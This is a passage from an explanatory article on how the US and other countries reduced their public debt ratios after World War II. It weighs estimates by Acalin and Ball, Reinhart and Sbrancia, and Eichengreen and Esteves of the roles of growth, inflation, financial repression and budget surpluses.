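Acalin and Ball's measure of interest is better for explaining what happened to the debt, because the debt equation balances only with the interest the government actually paid. Blanchard's market yields are more useful for a government deciding whether to borrow now, since a new bond pays today's rate. His tax adjustment matters less than it used to, because investors who pay no US tax on the interest, such as foreign central banks and the Federal Reserve, held 64 percent of the debt by 2018, up from 15 percent in 1950.

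Neither choice fixes another weakness in using Blanchard's averages to predict the future. He compares the interest rate that lenders agreed to with the nominal growth that followed, so any inflation they failed to foresee raises growth but not the interest rate. Some of the wide gap between growth and interest before 1980 comes from lenders underestimating inflation for years, and a government can't plan on that happening again. Blanchard himself called the assumption that the future will resemble the past "admittedly a big if", and said his purpose was not to argue for more debt.

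### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The Princeton economist Jonathan Payne (2024), who discussed Acalin and Ball's paper at a conference organised by Sweden's central bank, is sympathetic to their story but finds their calculation of the undistorted rate "not fully convincing". Payne helped build the database of Treasury securities that they used for the years up to 1960.

He considers yields from 1952 to 1961 a weak guide to what yields would have been in a free market from 1943 to 1951, because the government ran enormous deficits during the war and then large surpluses, while its budget was much steadier in the 1950s. He also points out that the results are sensitive to the rate chosen. Acalin and Ball tested the choice of rate and several other assumptions in the appendix to the journal version. The table gives the growth-only debt ratio in each case.

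| Change to the calculation | 1974 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 73.9 | 84.2 |
| Stand-in rates from 1952–1980 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Stand-in rates from 1952–2022 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Stand-in rates from the 1960s | 79.3 | 89.6 |
| Stand-in rates from the 1970s | 77.4 | 87.6 |
| Stand-in rates 2 points lower | 61.6 | 71.9 |
| Stand-in rates 1 point lower | 67.5 | 77.8 |
| Stand-in rates 1 point higher | 80.9 | 91.1 |
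| Stand-in rates 2 points higher | 88.5 | 98.7 |
| Lenders before 1943 expected no inflation | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| Lenders before 1943 expected 3 percent inflation | 74.8 | 85.0 |
| Age mix of the debt changes with new borrowing | 74.3 | 87.4 |
| Correction for Federal Reserve bond purchases, 2009–2015 | 73.9 | 87.5 |
| Residual set to zero | 78 | 77 |

Payne is right that the result is sensitive to the stand-in rate. Each percentage point moves the 1974 ratio by about six to eight points, more than any of the other changes. But choosing a different period for the stand-in always raises the ratio, which makes growth look less effective. To get a much lower ratio, Acalin and Ball have to cut the rates by two points, to between -0.3 and 0.7 percent. They see no reason to think free-market rates were that low, and presume that wartime spending pushed them above normal. The war years matter most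 because the government issued about 80 percent of its outstanding 1946 debt after the peg began. Even with rates cut by two points, growth alone explains only a little over half of the actual fall.

Acalin and Ball's treatment of older bonds also makes growth's contribution look larger. They make no correction for money lent before 1943, which in effect assumes that the lenders foresaw all the later inflation. Inflation averaged about 4.5 percent from 1947 to 1952, and these lenders had no experience of persistent inflation that would have led them to expect so much. The effect is small, at most about 2.5 points, because these bonds made up only a fifth of the debt in 1946. Acalin and Ball also leave out forms of financial repression other than the peg, such as caps on the interest banks could pay depositors, because they don't know how to measure the effect on government borrowing costs.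 Including them would raise the undistorted rate and reduce the share of the fall in debt attributed to growth.

Payne also objects that the rate still reflects the convenience yield. This is the extra interest investors give up to hold Treasuries instead of high-grade private bonds, because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell. He suggests recalculating the debt as if the government had paid what private borrowers pay. That would raise the growth-only path, perhaps by a lot. Adding 1.2 percentage points to the undistorted rate would eliminate the average gap between growth and interest from 1947 to 1979.

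Payne regards Acalin and Ball's result as a lower bound on the effect of distorted interest rates and his own as an upper bound. Where the effect falls between them depends on why investors accept the lower yield on Treasuries. If they willingly accept it in exchange for safety, the government has a real advantage that it would have kept without the peg. If regulations push banks into Treasuries, the lower yield is partly repression and should be counted as a distortion.

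Payne also objects that Acalin and Ball hold GDP, inflation and the undistorted rate fixed while they change the government's surpluses and debt. Acalin and Ball acknowledge this, and argue that it makes their debt paths too low, because more government debt would have raised real interest rates and reduced private investment, and both would have raised the debt ratio further. Payne mentions that larger deficits might also have stimulated the economy and raised GDP, which would push the debt ratio down. The size of that effect would depend on how much spare capacity the economy had, and the late 1940s mostly had high demand and rising prices.

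A different inflation rate would matter less for the growth-only path. Nearly all lenders on that path receive full compensation for inflation, so a higher or lower rate changes interest and nominal GDP by about the same amount. Real growth is the more serious uncertainty. Without the peg, the Federal Reserve would probably have raised interest rates to fight the inflation of 1946 to 1948, which might have slowed economic growth. Payne suggests building a full model of the economy to study these effects together.

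## How did governments hold interest rates below inflation?

Acalin and Ball estimate that interest rates held below the market level, together with surprise inflation, cut the US debt ratio by 28 percentage points by 1974. To do this, a government has to hold down the yield on its own bonds while prices rise, and keep savers from moving their money into something that pays better.

### The peg and the end of price controls

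*The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2015) describes how the United States pegged interest rates on its debt. The Treasury chose a yield for each maturity, from 0.375 percent on 90-day bills to 2.5 percent on the longest taxable bonds, and the Federal Reserve bought and sold bonds to keep their prices at face value.

Fixing a bond's price also fixes its yield. If market yields rose to 3 percent, a 20-year bond paying 2.5 percent on a face value of $100 would be worth only about $92.56. But nobody would sell at that price while the Federal Reserve was paying $100, so the yield couldn't rise to 3 percent. This guarantee made long-term bonds almost as safe to hold as cash. It also meant that the Federal Reserve gave up control of the money supply, because it had to buy whatever bonds people wanted to sell and paid for them with newly created money.

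During the war, price controls kept official inflation low, so a 2.5 percent yield seemed to offer a modest return after inflation. Many people expected inflation to stay low after the war, since most countries had seen little of it in the 1920s, and many economists were more worried about slow growth and unemployment. When the US government lifted most controls in 1946, the money that had built up during the war drove prices up quickly. The Treasury kept the peg anyway, because higher rates would have raised its interest bill.

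A saver who bought a $1,000 bond at 2.5 percent in mid-1946 and reinvested the interest at the same rate would have had $1,131 by mid-1951. Consumer prices rose by about 7 percent a year over that period, or 40 percent in total, so this money would have bought only what $807 bought in 1946. The saver would have lost 19 percent of the original purchasing power, before paying tax on the interest. At the 2.7 percent real return that Acalin and Ball use to approximate a free-market return on 30-year bonds, the saver would instead have had purchasing power of $1,142, a difference of about a third of the original investment.

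This saver never saw a loss in dollars. Until early 1951, the bond was always worth about $1,000, and the saver could have sold it on any business day.

### Why savers didn't leave

Investors who sold their bonds and put the money in a bank would generally have earned even less. Regulation Q, a rule from the 1930s, barred US banks from paying interest on checking accounts and capped what they could pay on savings accounts. Its official purpose was to keep competition for deposits from making banks unstable. The ceilings hardly changed until the early 1960s, when savings institutions exempt from them began to pay more than banks. The government extended the ceilings to those institutions in 1966. Congress voted in 1980 to end the system, and the change took full effect in 1986.

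Americans could not easily turn to gold either. President Franklin Roosevelt banned them from owning gold coins and bullion in 1933. The government extended the ban to gold held abroad in 1961 and lifted it only at the end of 1974. Buying shares with borrowed money was also difficult. In January 1946 the Federal Reserve set the margin requirement, the part of a share purchase that the buyer must pay in cash, at 100 percent, and it kept the requirement between 50 and 90 percent from 1947 to 1974. People with cash could still buy shares, so the American restrictions never closed off every alternative.

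Capital controls, which limit how much money people can move across borders, closed off foreign investments. They were part of the postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Britain's controls rested on a 1947 act that stayed in force until 1979. American controls were looser and partly informal. In the 1960s the Federal Reserve ran a nominally voluntary programme to limit lending abroad, and threatened banks that refused to take part. It applied similar pressure at home in September 1966, when it asked its member banks to restrain business lending and warned that those that didn't cooperate might be unable to borrow from it to support their loans. Savers who got their money out would often have gained little, because real returns on bonds and deposits were low or negative in most countries.

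Some governments also created what Reinhart and Sbrancia call a captive audience for government debt, by requiring banks to keep large reserves that earned no interest or by requiring banks and pension funds to hold government bonds. Italian banks, for example, had to hold minimum amounts of government bonds from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. Reinhart and Sbrancia list no such requirement among the American measures, so the term fits Italy better than the United States.

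These methods work only on debt in the government's own currency, and they work best when the lenders live in the country. After the war nearly all government debt met both conditions, because the Depression and the war had largely shut down private lending to foreign governments.

### The 1951 accord

By the end of the 1940s, some Federal Reserve officials were pushing to stop supporting bond prices and let interest rates rise. In March 1951, after several rounds of negotiation, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury announced an agreement, known as the accord, that ended the peg.

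The Treasury now had to worry that owners of long-term bonds would all sell before prices fell. It offered to exchange their 2.5 percent bonds, which had 16 to 21 years left to run, for 2.75 percent bonds that had 29.5 years to run and that they could not sell on the market. William McChesney Martin, then assistant secretary of the Treasury and soon to be chairman of the Federal Reserve, admitted to Federal Reserve officials that some people would think this was a trick, and said that it was one. He said the aim was to "lock up as much as possible of these longer-term issues".

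The accord freed Treasury yields, but the ceilings on deposit rates and the gold ban lasted decades longer, and the Federal Reserve added its programme to limit foreign lending in the 1960s. Reinhart and Sbrancia therefore count the whole period from 1945 to 1980 as financial repression, but Acalin and Ball treat yields after 1951 as market rates.

### Measuring the liquidation effect

Carmen Reinhart of Harvard and Belen Sbrancia of the International Monetary Fund collected records of individual government securities for 12 countries. Seven of these had built up large war debts: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Belgium, France, Italy and Japan. The other five were Argentina, India, Ireland, South Africa and Sweden. For each country and year, Reinhart and Sbrancia calculate i, the average coupon rate on all the government's domestic debt, weighted by the amount outstanding.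 They then adjust it for consumer price inflation, π:

r = (i − π) / (1 + π)

"The Liquidation of Government Debt" calls any year in which the real interest rate on government debt is negative a liquidation year, because inflation reduces the real value of the debt by more than interest adds to it. The liquidation effect is the size of the negative real rate multiplied by the debt. For example, if debt equals GDP, the coupon rate is 2.5 percent and inflation is 7 percent, the real rate is −4.2 percent and the liquidation effect is 4.2 percent of GDP.

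A government can also save money when r is positive but below the free-market real rate. Reinhart and Sbrancia's second measure includes this saving by multiplying the debt by the difference between the two rates. Nearly every country had controls, so they can't observe the free-market rate and instead try values of 1, 2 and 3 percent. In the example above, the government saves 5.2 percent of GDP if the free-market rate is 1 percent and 7.2 percent if it is 3 percent. If inflation were only 1.5 percent, r would be about 1 percent and the liquidation effect would be zero, while the saving by this measure would be between zero and 2 percent of GDP.

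Real interest rates in the advanced economies were negative in about half the years from 1945 to 1980, and less than a tenth of the time between the early 1980s and the 2008 financial crisis. The average real return on their Treasury bills was −1.6 percent from 1945 to 1980 and 3.0 percent from 1981 to 2007, according to Reinhart and Sbrancia's 2014 draft. In the United States, the real rate on government debt reached 3 percent in only two years between 1945 and 1980.

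Across the 12 countries, average interest savings ranged from about 1 to 5 percent of GDP a year. For the United States, they averaged 1.0 percent if the free-market real rate was 1 percent, and 2.1 percent if it was 3 percent. Over the whole period, the higher figure adds up to 76 percent of GDP, according to Reinhart and Sbrancia. The lower one adds up to 36 percent, and a free-market real rate of 2.3 percent, Acalin and Ball's average for 1947 to 1979, would give about 62 percent. These totals don't measure how far repression lowered the debt ratio by 1980, because growth would have shrunk much of the extra debt relative to GDP.

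The averages also hide how uneven the effect was. The right-hand column covers the seven countries with large war debts.

| Period | Share of US years with a negative real rate | Average liquidation effect, seven countries (percent of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 58% | 6.8 |
| 1957–1968 | 17% | 0.2 |
| 1969–1980 | 75% | 1.0 |

In the 1970s real rates were negative more often than after the war, but governments gained much less because their debts were smaller. Between these two periods, the liquidation effect almost disappeared though most of the regulations were still in force, because rules that hold down interest rates do not push real rates below zero without inflation.

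### Why the estimates changed

In the first draft of their paper, from March 2011, Reinhart and Sbrancia estimated the liquidation effect at 3 to 4 percent of GDP a year for the United States and the United Kingdom. The version that the Bank for International Settlements published that November, Reinhart and Sbrancia (2011), lowered this to 2.3 percent for the United States and 3.0 percent for the United Kingdom. It covered ten countries, not including France and Japan. The 2015 version gives a range of 2 to 3.5 percent for the two countries, specified as an average "per liquidation year".

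The November 2011 figures must also be averages over liquidation years only, although the text presents them as yearly averages. In that version, the US real rate averaged −3.5 percent in liquidation years, which made up half of all years. For the effect to average 2.3 percent of GDP over all years, debt in the liquidation years would have had to average about 131 percent of GDP, but on Reinhart and Sbrancia's own measure it never exceeded 121 percent. The average over all years is therefore about half as large, a little over 1 percent of GDP. Their remark that 2 to 3 percent a year adds up to 20 to 30 percent of GDP within a decade is true only if real rates are negative in every year of that decade.

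The cut between March and November 2011 is harder to explain. The best-known figure from the 2015 version, 1 to 5 percent of GDP, measures savings against an assumed free-market rate in all years and for all 12 countries, so it is not another revision of the same number.

### Do negative real rates prove repression?

Two economists commented on the paper at the 2011 conference where Reinhart presented it, and the Bank for International Settlements printed their remarks with the November version. One of them, Ignazio Visco of the Bank of Italy, accepted that low interest rates probably did much to reduce British and American debt. But he objected that Reinhart and Sbrancia show that regulation and low real rates coincided without testing whether one caused the other, and he doubted that regulation was the only cause.

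Alan Taylor, then at Morgan Stanley, suggested another cause of low real interest rates. Frightened investors will accept a negative return in exchange for safety, much as people pay for a safe deposit box. In the late 1940s savers remembered the bank failures of the Depression and saw the Cold War beginning, and in the 1970s they lived through oil shocks and the collapse of fixed exchange rates. A strong desire to save would also lower real rates, without financial repression.

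Reinhart and Sbrancia offer some evidence that real interest rates were not naturally low after the war. In standard growth theory, real rates are high when incomes are rising fast, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Yet real rates were lower in the fast-growing decades before 1980 than in the slower ones after. Reinhart and Sbrancia also cite Thomas Laubach and John Williams's estimate of the neutral rate in the United States, which falls below zero only in 2012 and 2013. This is evidence against a naturally negative rate in the 1970s, but not in the 1940s, because the estimate starts in 1961.

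Before 1951, the Federal Reserve openly fixed yields on US government debt, so the evidence of financial repression in that period doesn't depend on negative real rates. How much higher yields would have been in a free market is uncertain. The evidence of repression in later decades is much less direct.

Surprise inflation is the more serious alternative explanation for the government's gain. Reinhart and Sbrancia split that gain into two parts. One is the amount by which the free-market interest rate exceeds the actual rate, which they attribute to repression, and the other is the amount by which inflation exceeds expectations. They can't observe expectations, so they count the years when inflation was unusually high. The 2011 version of their paper counts a year as a surprise if inflation is more than two standard deviations above its average over the previous ten years. Only a quarter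 of liquidation years qualify, and a third of those in the United States. The 2015 version replaces the ten-year average with a statistical forecast and finds a 17 to 42 percent overlap between liquidation years and surprise years, depending on how uncertain the forecasts are. Reinhart and Sbrancia conclude that repression mattered more than surprises, except in the 1970s, and add that controlled interest rates can produce negative real returns even when savers foresee inflation perfectly.

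These tests are too weak to support that ranking. Inflation can be far enough above expectations to cost lenders a lot without passing a threshold of two standard deviations. The tests also count years rather than the amount lenders lost, so 1946, when the US real rate was almost −14 percent, counts the same as a year when the rate was just below zero. And they compare inflation with recent experience or a current forecast, while the loss on a long-term bond depends on what the buyer expected when the government sold it. The 2011 test labels 1946 a surprise for the United States but not 1947 or 1948, although someone who bought a 20-year bond in 1944 had not expected the inflation of any of those years.

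Another problem with the 2015 forecasts is that their method forces surprises to cancel out over the whole period, as Reinhart and Sbrancia mention in a footnote. The method therefore can't detect lenders underestimating inflation for years on end, which Acalin and Ball find happened in the 1960s and 1970s.

Taylor also criticised the liquidation effect for counting only the years when lenders lost. It leaves out years when inflation was unusually low and lenders earned more than they expected. Temporary jumps in food or oil prices therefore create liquidation years without gains in other years to offset them, so he recommended averaging inflation over three or five years. The interest-savings measure in the 2015 version largely fixes this problem, because it includes every year and turns negative when lenders do well.

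Finally, he questioned whether governments had intended to reduce their debts this way. Economists usually blame the inflation of the 1970s on mistakes by central banks, and governments had little reason to inflate away debts that were then close to record lows. Even the price controls of the 1940s may have been wartime emergency measures rather than part of a plan to reduce debt. Reinhart and Sbrancia argue, however, that policymakers of the 1940s understood very well the combined effect of inflation and capped interest rates. They point to *How to Pay for the War* (1940), in which John Maynard Keynes called inflation "a mighty tax gatherer". Keynes himself preferred a one-time tax on wealth, though he thought governments were unlikely to adopt it.

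### Who paid, and what it did to the economy

Repression and inflation move wealth from lenders to borrowers, and the largest borrower after the war was the government. In the November 2011 figures, the US liquidation effect was worth 13.4 percent of tax revenue. No legislature had to vote for it, and Reinhart and Sbrancia think it appeals partly because most voters notice a tax increase but not a low real interest rate.

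Bank depositors, like bondholders, lost purchasing power to inflation. Real deposit rates in the advanced economies averaged −1.9 percent from 1945 to 1980, slightly worse than the return on Treasury bills. Some of what depositors lost may have gone to the banks. Taylor attributes the low deposit rates of the 1940s and 1950s partly to weak competition among banks, which would mean that bank shareholders gained as well as the Treasury. How the losses were divided between rich and poor households is largely unknown. Reinhart and Sbrancia write that the effects of repression on growth and on the distribution of wealth "are not well understood".

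Savers react when their losses are large enough. Argentina's real interest rate averaged about −21 percent, compared with −3.5 percent in British liquidation years, yet the liquidation effect was about 3 percent of GDP in both countries. Argentines had moved their money out of government debt, and often out of the country, which left less debt for inflation to erode.

Evidence on the effects of the milder repression in rich countries is mixed. Taylor noted that tight financial rules coincided with fast growth, high investment and low unemployment from 1945 to 1975, and that growth was slower and crises were more common after liberalisation. Reinhart and Sbrancia agree that systemic banking crises were rare under repression. But the two periods also differed in many other ways, including the recovery from the war, and Taylor himself warned against inferring causation from the correlation.

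Visco was more concerned about the effect on governments. Italy's controls and unexpected inflation contained its debt in the 1970s while it ran large primary deficits. The deficits continued after the controls ended in the 1980s, and the debt ratio rose by more than 30 percentage points between 1983 and 1990. He calculated that holding primary deficits to 1.5 percent of GDP from 1972 to 1982, instead of 4.5 percent, would have kept the debt on the same path without any liquidation.

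Repression may even raise the debt ratio. *Financial repression in general equilibrium* (Kliem, Kriwoluzky and colleagues, 2024) studied the United States from 1948 to 1974, allowing for the response of the whole economy. Low yields reduce the government's interest bill, but they also change how much people save and how much firms invest. If output is lower as a result, the debt ratio can end up higher than it would have been without repression. *An easy way out* (Kliem and colleagues, 2024), a summary for the German central bank, suggests that this happened in the postwar United States. Acalin and Ball's estimate of 28 points may therefore be too high, because it holds GDP fixed.

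## Did other countries' debts fall for the same reasons?

Debt ratios fell after the war in most rich countries, but for different reasons. France inflated away its debt while running large primary deficits, whereas Switzerland's ratio fell by 52 percentage points with very little inflation. The Allies wiped out most of Germany's domestic debt when they replaced its currency.

Eichengreen and Esteves collected data on central government debt in 183 countries from 1800 to 2019 and found up to 378 episodes in which the debt ratio fell substantially.

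The number of episodes depends on the definition. The 378 episodes include every fall of at least 10 percent of GDP, over any number of years. Requiring a fall of at least 15 percent of GDP over ten years leaves 59, and requiring 25 percent leaves 46. In the longer episodes, Eichengreen and Esteves allow brief increases of up to a tenth of the total fall.

They leave out defaults, debt relief and forced restructurings, and they note that data are often missing for the worst inflations. Their averages therefore omit many cases in which lenders lost nearly everything. Germany and Japan are not on their list of the 30 largest ten-year reductions, although both countries' war debts almost disappeared.

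### Separating inflation from interest

To measure inflation's contribution, Eichengreen and Esteves split the debt equation into more parts. In the notation used earlier, with π for inflation and g for real growth, the yearly change in the debt ratio is:

d(t) − d(t−1) = −p + [i / (1 + z) − g / (1 + z) − π / (1 + π)] × d(t−1) + residual

A simple formula that multiplies the debt by the inflation rate overstates how much inflation reduces the debt-to-GDP ratio, and the error grows as inflation rises. Suppose debt equals GDP, the interest rate is 4 percent, real growth is 3 percent, inflation is 10 percent and the primary balance is zero. Under the exact formula, interest adds 3.5 points to the ratio, growth subtracts 2.6 and inflation subtracts 9.1, so the ratio falls by 8.2 points. The simple formula gives 10 points for inflation. For postwar France, inflation's contribution is 260 percent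 of the fall in debt under the simple formula and 184 percent under the exact one.

These contributions are gross, so Eichengreen and Esteves subtract the effect of interest to see whether inflation reduced debt on net. The result is positive only if the interest rate was below inflation, which is the same strict test that Reinhart and Sbrancia use for their liquidation effect.

### When inflation helped

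This table uses the broadest definition of a reduction. The last column covers the three quarters of episodes with complete data.

| Period | Episodes | Average fall (points of GDP) | Average length (years) | Inflation's average share of the fall, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1913 | 72 | 31 | 7 | 31% |
| 1919–1939 | 40 | 28 | 7 | 37% |
| 1945–1982 | 56 | 65 | 17 | 94% |
| 1983–2019 | 199 | 41 | 8 | 80% |

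Inflation contributed most between 1945 and 1982, when financial repression and long maturities kept interest rates from catching up with it. *Reducing public debt* (Bernardini, Cottarelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar pattern in advanced economies. High and unexpected inflation eroded much of the debt just after the war, and then a mix of repression, fast growth and moderate inflation reduced it further.

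Inflation lowered the debt ratio by more than interest raised it in only 14 of the 30 largest ten-year reductions. It did so in six of the eight reductions that began between 1946 and 1969, but in only eight of the other 22.

Eichengreen and Esteves argue that interest rates catch up with inflation if a debt reduction lasts long enough. They point out that in the ten-year reductions of 1945 to 1982, inflation's contribution net of interest averaged −18 percent of the fall in debt. But the median was plus 33 percent, so a few extreme cases must be pulling the average down, and in a typical long reduction of that period inflation reduced debt by more than interest added to it.

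Debt reductions were most common when inflation was low and stable, as it was around 1900 and from the early 1990s to the 2008 financial crisis. Between 1994 and 2008, more than a fifth of all countries were reducing their debt. Eichengreen and Esteves suggest that lenders who trusted the central bank did not demand higher interest rates after a modest rise in inflation, so even mild inflation could reduce debt.

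The timing alone can't establish this, because stable periods also had other advantages. For example, Saudi Arabia's debt ratio fell by 93 points between 2003 and 2012, when oil prices were high, but its primary surpluses over those years added up to more than the whole fall. Also, although reductions were less common between 1945 and 1982 than later, on average they were larger and lasted twice as long.

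### Two falls of 33 points

The debt ratio fell by about 33 points in France between 1947 and 1956, and by the same amount in Britain between 1969 and 1978. Eichengreen and Esteves give each factor's contribution as a share of the fall. Multiplying that share by the size of the fall gives the contribution in points of GDP. A minus sign means the factor raised the ratio.

| Cause | France, share | France, points | Britain, share | Britain, points |
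|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 184% | 61 | 159% | 52 |
| Real growth | 66% | 22 | 34% | 11 |
| Primary balance | −121% | −40 | 50% | 16 |
| Interest | −30% | −10 | −115% | −38 |
| Residual | 1% | 0 | −28% | −9 |
| Total | 100% | 33 | 100% | 33 |

Inflation's share of the fall can exceed 100 percent because other items pushed the ratio up. In France, inflation and growth together lowered the ratio by 83 points, but primary deficits and interest raised it by 50. The ratio therefore fell by 33 points, and inflation's 61 points are 184 percent of that.

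France ran deficits averaging 6 percent of GDP a year from 1946 to 1953 to pay for reconstruction and the war in Indochina, yet its debt ratio kept falling. Much of the drop came in 1947 and 1948, when the ratio fell from 64 to 48 percent. Inflation averaged more than 50 percent a year in that period, while government bonds yielded 1.1 percent.

Until September 1948, the French central bank bought large amounts of government debt, which added to the inflation. It then reached an agreement with the Treasury, much like the American accord of 1951, that ended new central bank loans to cover deficits. The government turned to the commercial banks instead. Each bank had to keep at least 95 percent of the government securities it held in September 1948 and put a fifth of its new lending into government bonds. Inflation slowed to low double digits and later low single digits, but the interest rate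 on the debt remained below inflation.

British inflation was also high, reaching 24 percent in 1975, but interest cancelled 72 percent of its effect on the debt ratio, compared with 16 percent in France. Britain had loosened its exchange controls and bank regulations by then, so lenders could demand higher rates. After interest, inflation took only about 14 points off the British ratio, slightly less than primary surpluses did. The residual is large because the pound fell steeply, which made foreign-currency debts more expensive.

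### Britain from its postwar peak

The fall in the 1970s was the last part of a much larger decline. According to *Post-World War II debt reduction*, by Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, British debt peaked at around 270 percent of GDP shortly after the war and was below 50 percent by 1976. In pounds, the debt more than doubled, from £27 billion to £64 billion. Almost all the increase came from borrowing to pay interest, because governments ran primary surpluses averaging 1.6 percent of GDP.

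Over those 30 years, real growth averaged 2.3 percent a year, inflation 6.5 percent and the interest rate on the debt 3.6 percent. The real interest rate was therefore about −2.9 percent, which accounted for more of the 5.2-point gap between nominal growth and the interest rate than real growth did. If the real interest rate had been zero and the primary budget balanced, growth of 2.3 percent would have reduced the ratio only to about 136 percent.

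The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2014) finds in *Reducing High Public Debt Ratios* that the real interest rate was negative in eight of the 21 years from 1950 to 1970 and averaged slightly above zero. But the Office for Budget Responsibility counts 24 negative years out of 30, more than is possible on Crafts's figures even if the rate was negative in every year before 1950 and after 1970. The two must be measuring interest differently, so it is uncertain how much of the gap came from negative real rates and how much from growth.

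Crafts attributes 73 points of the 135-point fall in the debt ratio between 1950 and 1970 to growth above the interest rate, 49 to primary surpluses and 13 to the residual. In the 1950s, inflation averaged 4.2 percent, above the 3.2 percent the government paid on its debt. In the 1960s, the government paid 5.0 percent, above average inflation of 3.7 percent, but the ratio kept falling because of growth and surpluses. Eichengreen and Esteves also conclude that financial repression played a major part only in the first postwar decade.

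Britain's experience after World War I suggests that surpluses alone would not have been enough. Primary surpluses averaged 6.2 percent of GDP from 1921 to 1938, nearly three times the average for 1950 to 1970, but debt was 147 percent of GDP at the start and still 144 percent at the end. The government was trying to return to the gold standard at the prewar exchange rate, which required lower prices. Prices fell by 16 percent in 1922 alone, which raised the real value of the debt. Between 1921 and 1933, surpluses reduced the debt ratio by 89 percentage points, but interest, deflation and weak growth added 149.

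### Germany and Japan

Germany came out of the war with far more debt than it could repay. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts state debt in 1945 at about 400 billion Reichsmarks. That was about four times national output in 1938, the last full year of peace. Price controls had kept inflation down during the war, so people held large savings that could buy very little.

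In June 1948, the Western Allies replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark in their zones. Wages and prices stayed the same in the new currency, but savers ended up with only 6.5 new marks for every 100 old marks in cash or bank deposits. They lost about as much as if prices had risen fifteenfold overnight. The new West German state took over hardly any of the old Reich's domestic debt, and creditors agreed in London in 1953 to cut Germany's foreign debts from 29.7 billion marks to 14.5 billion.

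The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Albrecht Ritschl* (2012), puts West Germany's debt at less than 20 percent of GDP in the 1950s, compared with close to 200 percent in Western Europe. The 200 percent figure fits Britain in 1950 but is far too high for France, where the ratio was already 33 percent by 1953. Still, fast growth in the 1950s can't explain West Germany's low debt, because most of the old debt was gone before that growth began.

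Japan also tried a currency conversion, in early 1946, but within months as many banknotes were in circulation as before. Inflation wiped out most of the debt's real value instead. Wholesale prices rose 55-fold between 1944 and 1948, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance. Government debt only grew to about three and a half times its size, from 150 billion yen in mid-1945 to 531 billion in mid-1949, according to the history *Japan's Postwar Economy*, even though the government kept running deficits. The dates don't match exactly, but the debt must have lost more than nine tenths of its real value.

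Eichengreen, El-Ganainy and colleagues (2019), in *Public Debt Through the Ages*, calculate that Japan's debt ratio fell by 98 percent between 1946 and 1964, or about 11 points a year, which implies a starting ratio of a little over 200 percent. Britain's ratio took 35 years to fall by 85 percent. But investors in Japan became unwilling to hold long-term bonds, and medium- and long-term domestic debt fell by 33 percentage points as a share of the total. The central bank's share rose by 40 points.

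### Why the causes differed

Eichengreen and colleagues also calculate a postwar average for Australia, Canada, France, Britain and the United States. Growth above the interest rate accounts for 75 percent of the fall in debt and primary surpluses for 46 percent, while the residual offsets the equivalent of 21 percent of the fall. The average understates the role of inflation because it excludes Germany and Japan and includes France only from 1949, after the worst inflation there.

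The percentages in the table below are shares of each fall in debt, calculated from Eichengreen and Esteves's data. They don't add up to 100 because they leave out the residual. The figure for Japan comes from Eichengreen and colleagues.

| Country and period | Fall (points of GDP) | Inflation minus interest | Growth | Primary balance | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1948 | Nearly all domestic debt | – | – | – | Currency reform |
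| Japan, 1946–1964 | About 210 | – | – | – | Very high inflation |
| France, 1947–1956 | 33 | 154% | 66% | −121% | Inflation |
| Australia, 1947–1956 | 55 | 67% | 44% | 31% | Inflation |
| Britain, 1947–1956 | 131 | 49% | 26% | 20% | Inflation |
| Britain, 1958–1967 | 41 | −19% | 69% | 33% | Growth |
| Britain, 1969–1978 | 33 | 44% | 34% | 50% | Surpluses and inflation |
| United States, 1947–1956 | 66 | 21% | 39% | 44% | Surpluses and growth |
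| Switzerland, 1946–1955 | 52 | −15% | 43% | 39% | Growth and surpluses |
| Belgium, 1996–2005 | 33 | −123% | 72% | 134% | Surpluses |
| Canada, 1997–2006 | 31 | −81% | 53% | 139% | Surpluses |

Maturity explains part of the variation, because bonds keep paying the interest rate set when they were issued. The average rate on British debt was 2.4 percent in 1950 and didn't reach 6.5 percent until 1970. Inflation also reduces debt ratios more when it rises suddenly. In Bulgaria, it jumped from 125 percent in 1996 to more than 1,000 percent in 1997, before lenders could fully adjust, and the debt ratio fell from 113 to 65 percent despite a deep recession and expensive bank rescues. In Hungary, inflation averaged 17 percent from 1994 to 2001, which gave lenders time to demand higher rates.

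Controls kept lenders from moving their money elsewhere or demanding higher interest rates. In Britain, the finance minister rather than the central bank set interest rates, and in 1951 the government made banks exchange short-term Treasury bills for longer bonds. Interest offset 40 percent of the reduction in the debt ratio from inflation between 1947 and 1956, when these controls were tight, but more than all of it between 1958 and 1967. Interest offset more in the second period partly because controls were looser and partly because the government was replacing low-interest wartime debt.

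Differences in budget policy were just as large. France could run deficits only because inflation was reducing the real value of its debt faster than new borrowing added to it. Belgium and Canada, where inflation was low and interest rates were well above it, relied on primary surpluses. Britain ran surpluses after the war even as it built a welfare state, partly because unemployment below 2 percent kept spending on benefits low.

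Growth helped in every case in the table with a breakdown, though it was the largest contributor only in Switzerland and in Britain between 1958 and 1967. These figures probably understate its role, because they count the extra tax revenue from growth toward surpluses. In *The Historical Importance of Growth and Inflation in Reducing High UK Public Debt Ratios*, Brooks and Needham include this effect for Britain and find that growth did more than inflation to reduce the debt ratio after World War II. Eichengreen and Esteves's figures suggest the reverse for the first postwar decade.

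## Could the postwar methods work on today's debt?

The US debt ratio in 2026 is close to its 1946 level, but the conditions that let surpluses, inflation and low interest rates reduce it after the war are mostly gone.

| | After World War II | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 106% in 1946 | Projected 101% in 2026 |
| Primary balance | Surplus of 3.6% of GDP in 1947 and 6.3% in 1948 | Projected deficit of 2.6% of GDP in 2026 |
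| Average age of the debt | About 4.4 years in 1951 | About 2.2 years in 2022 |
| Lenders | Almost all American | Worldwide, with Japan the largest foreign holder |
| Federal Reserve | Capped yields until 1951 | Has begun raising interest rates |
| Gold | Illegal for most Americans to own | Legal |

### Surpluses with no war to end

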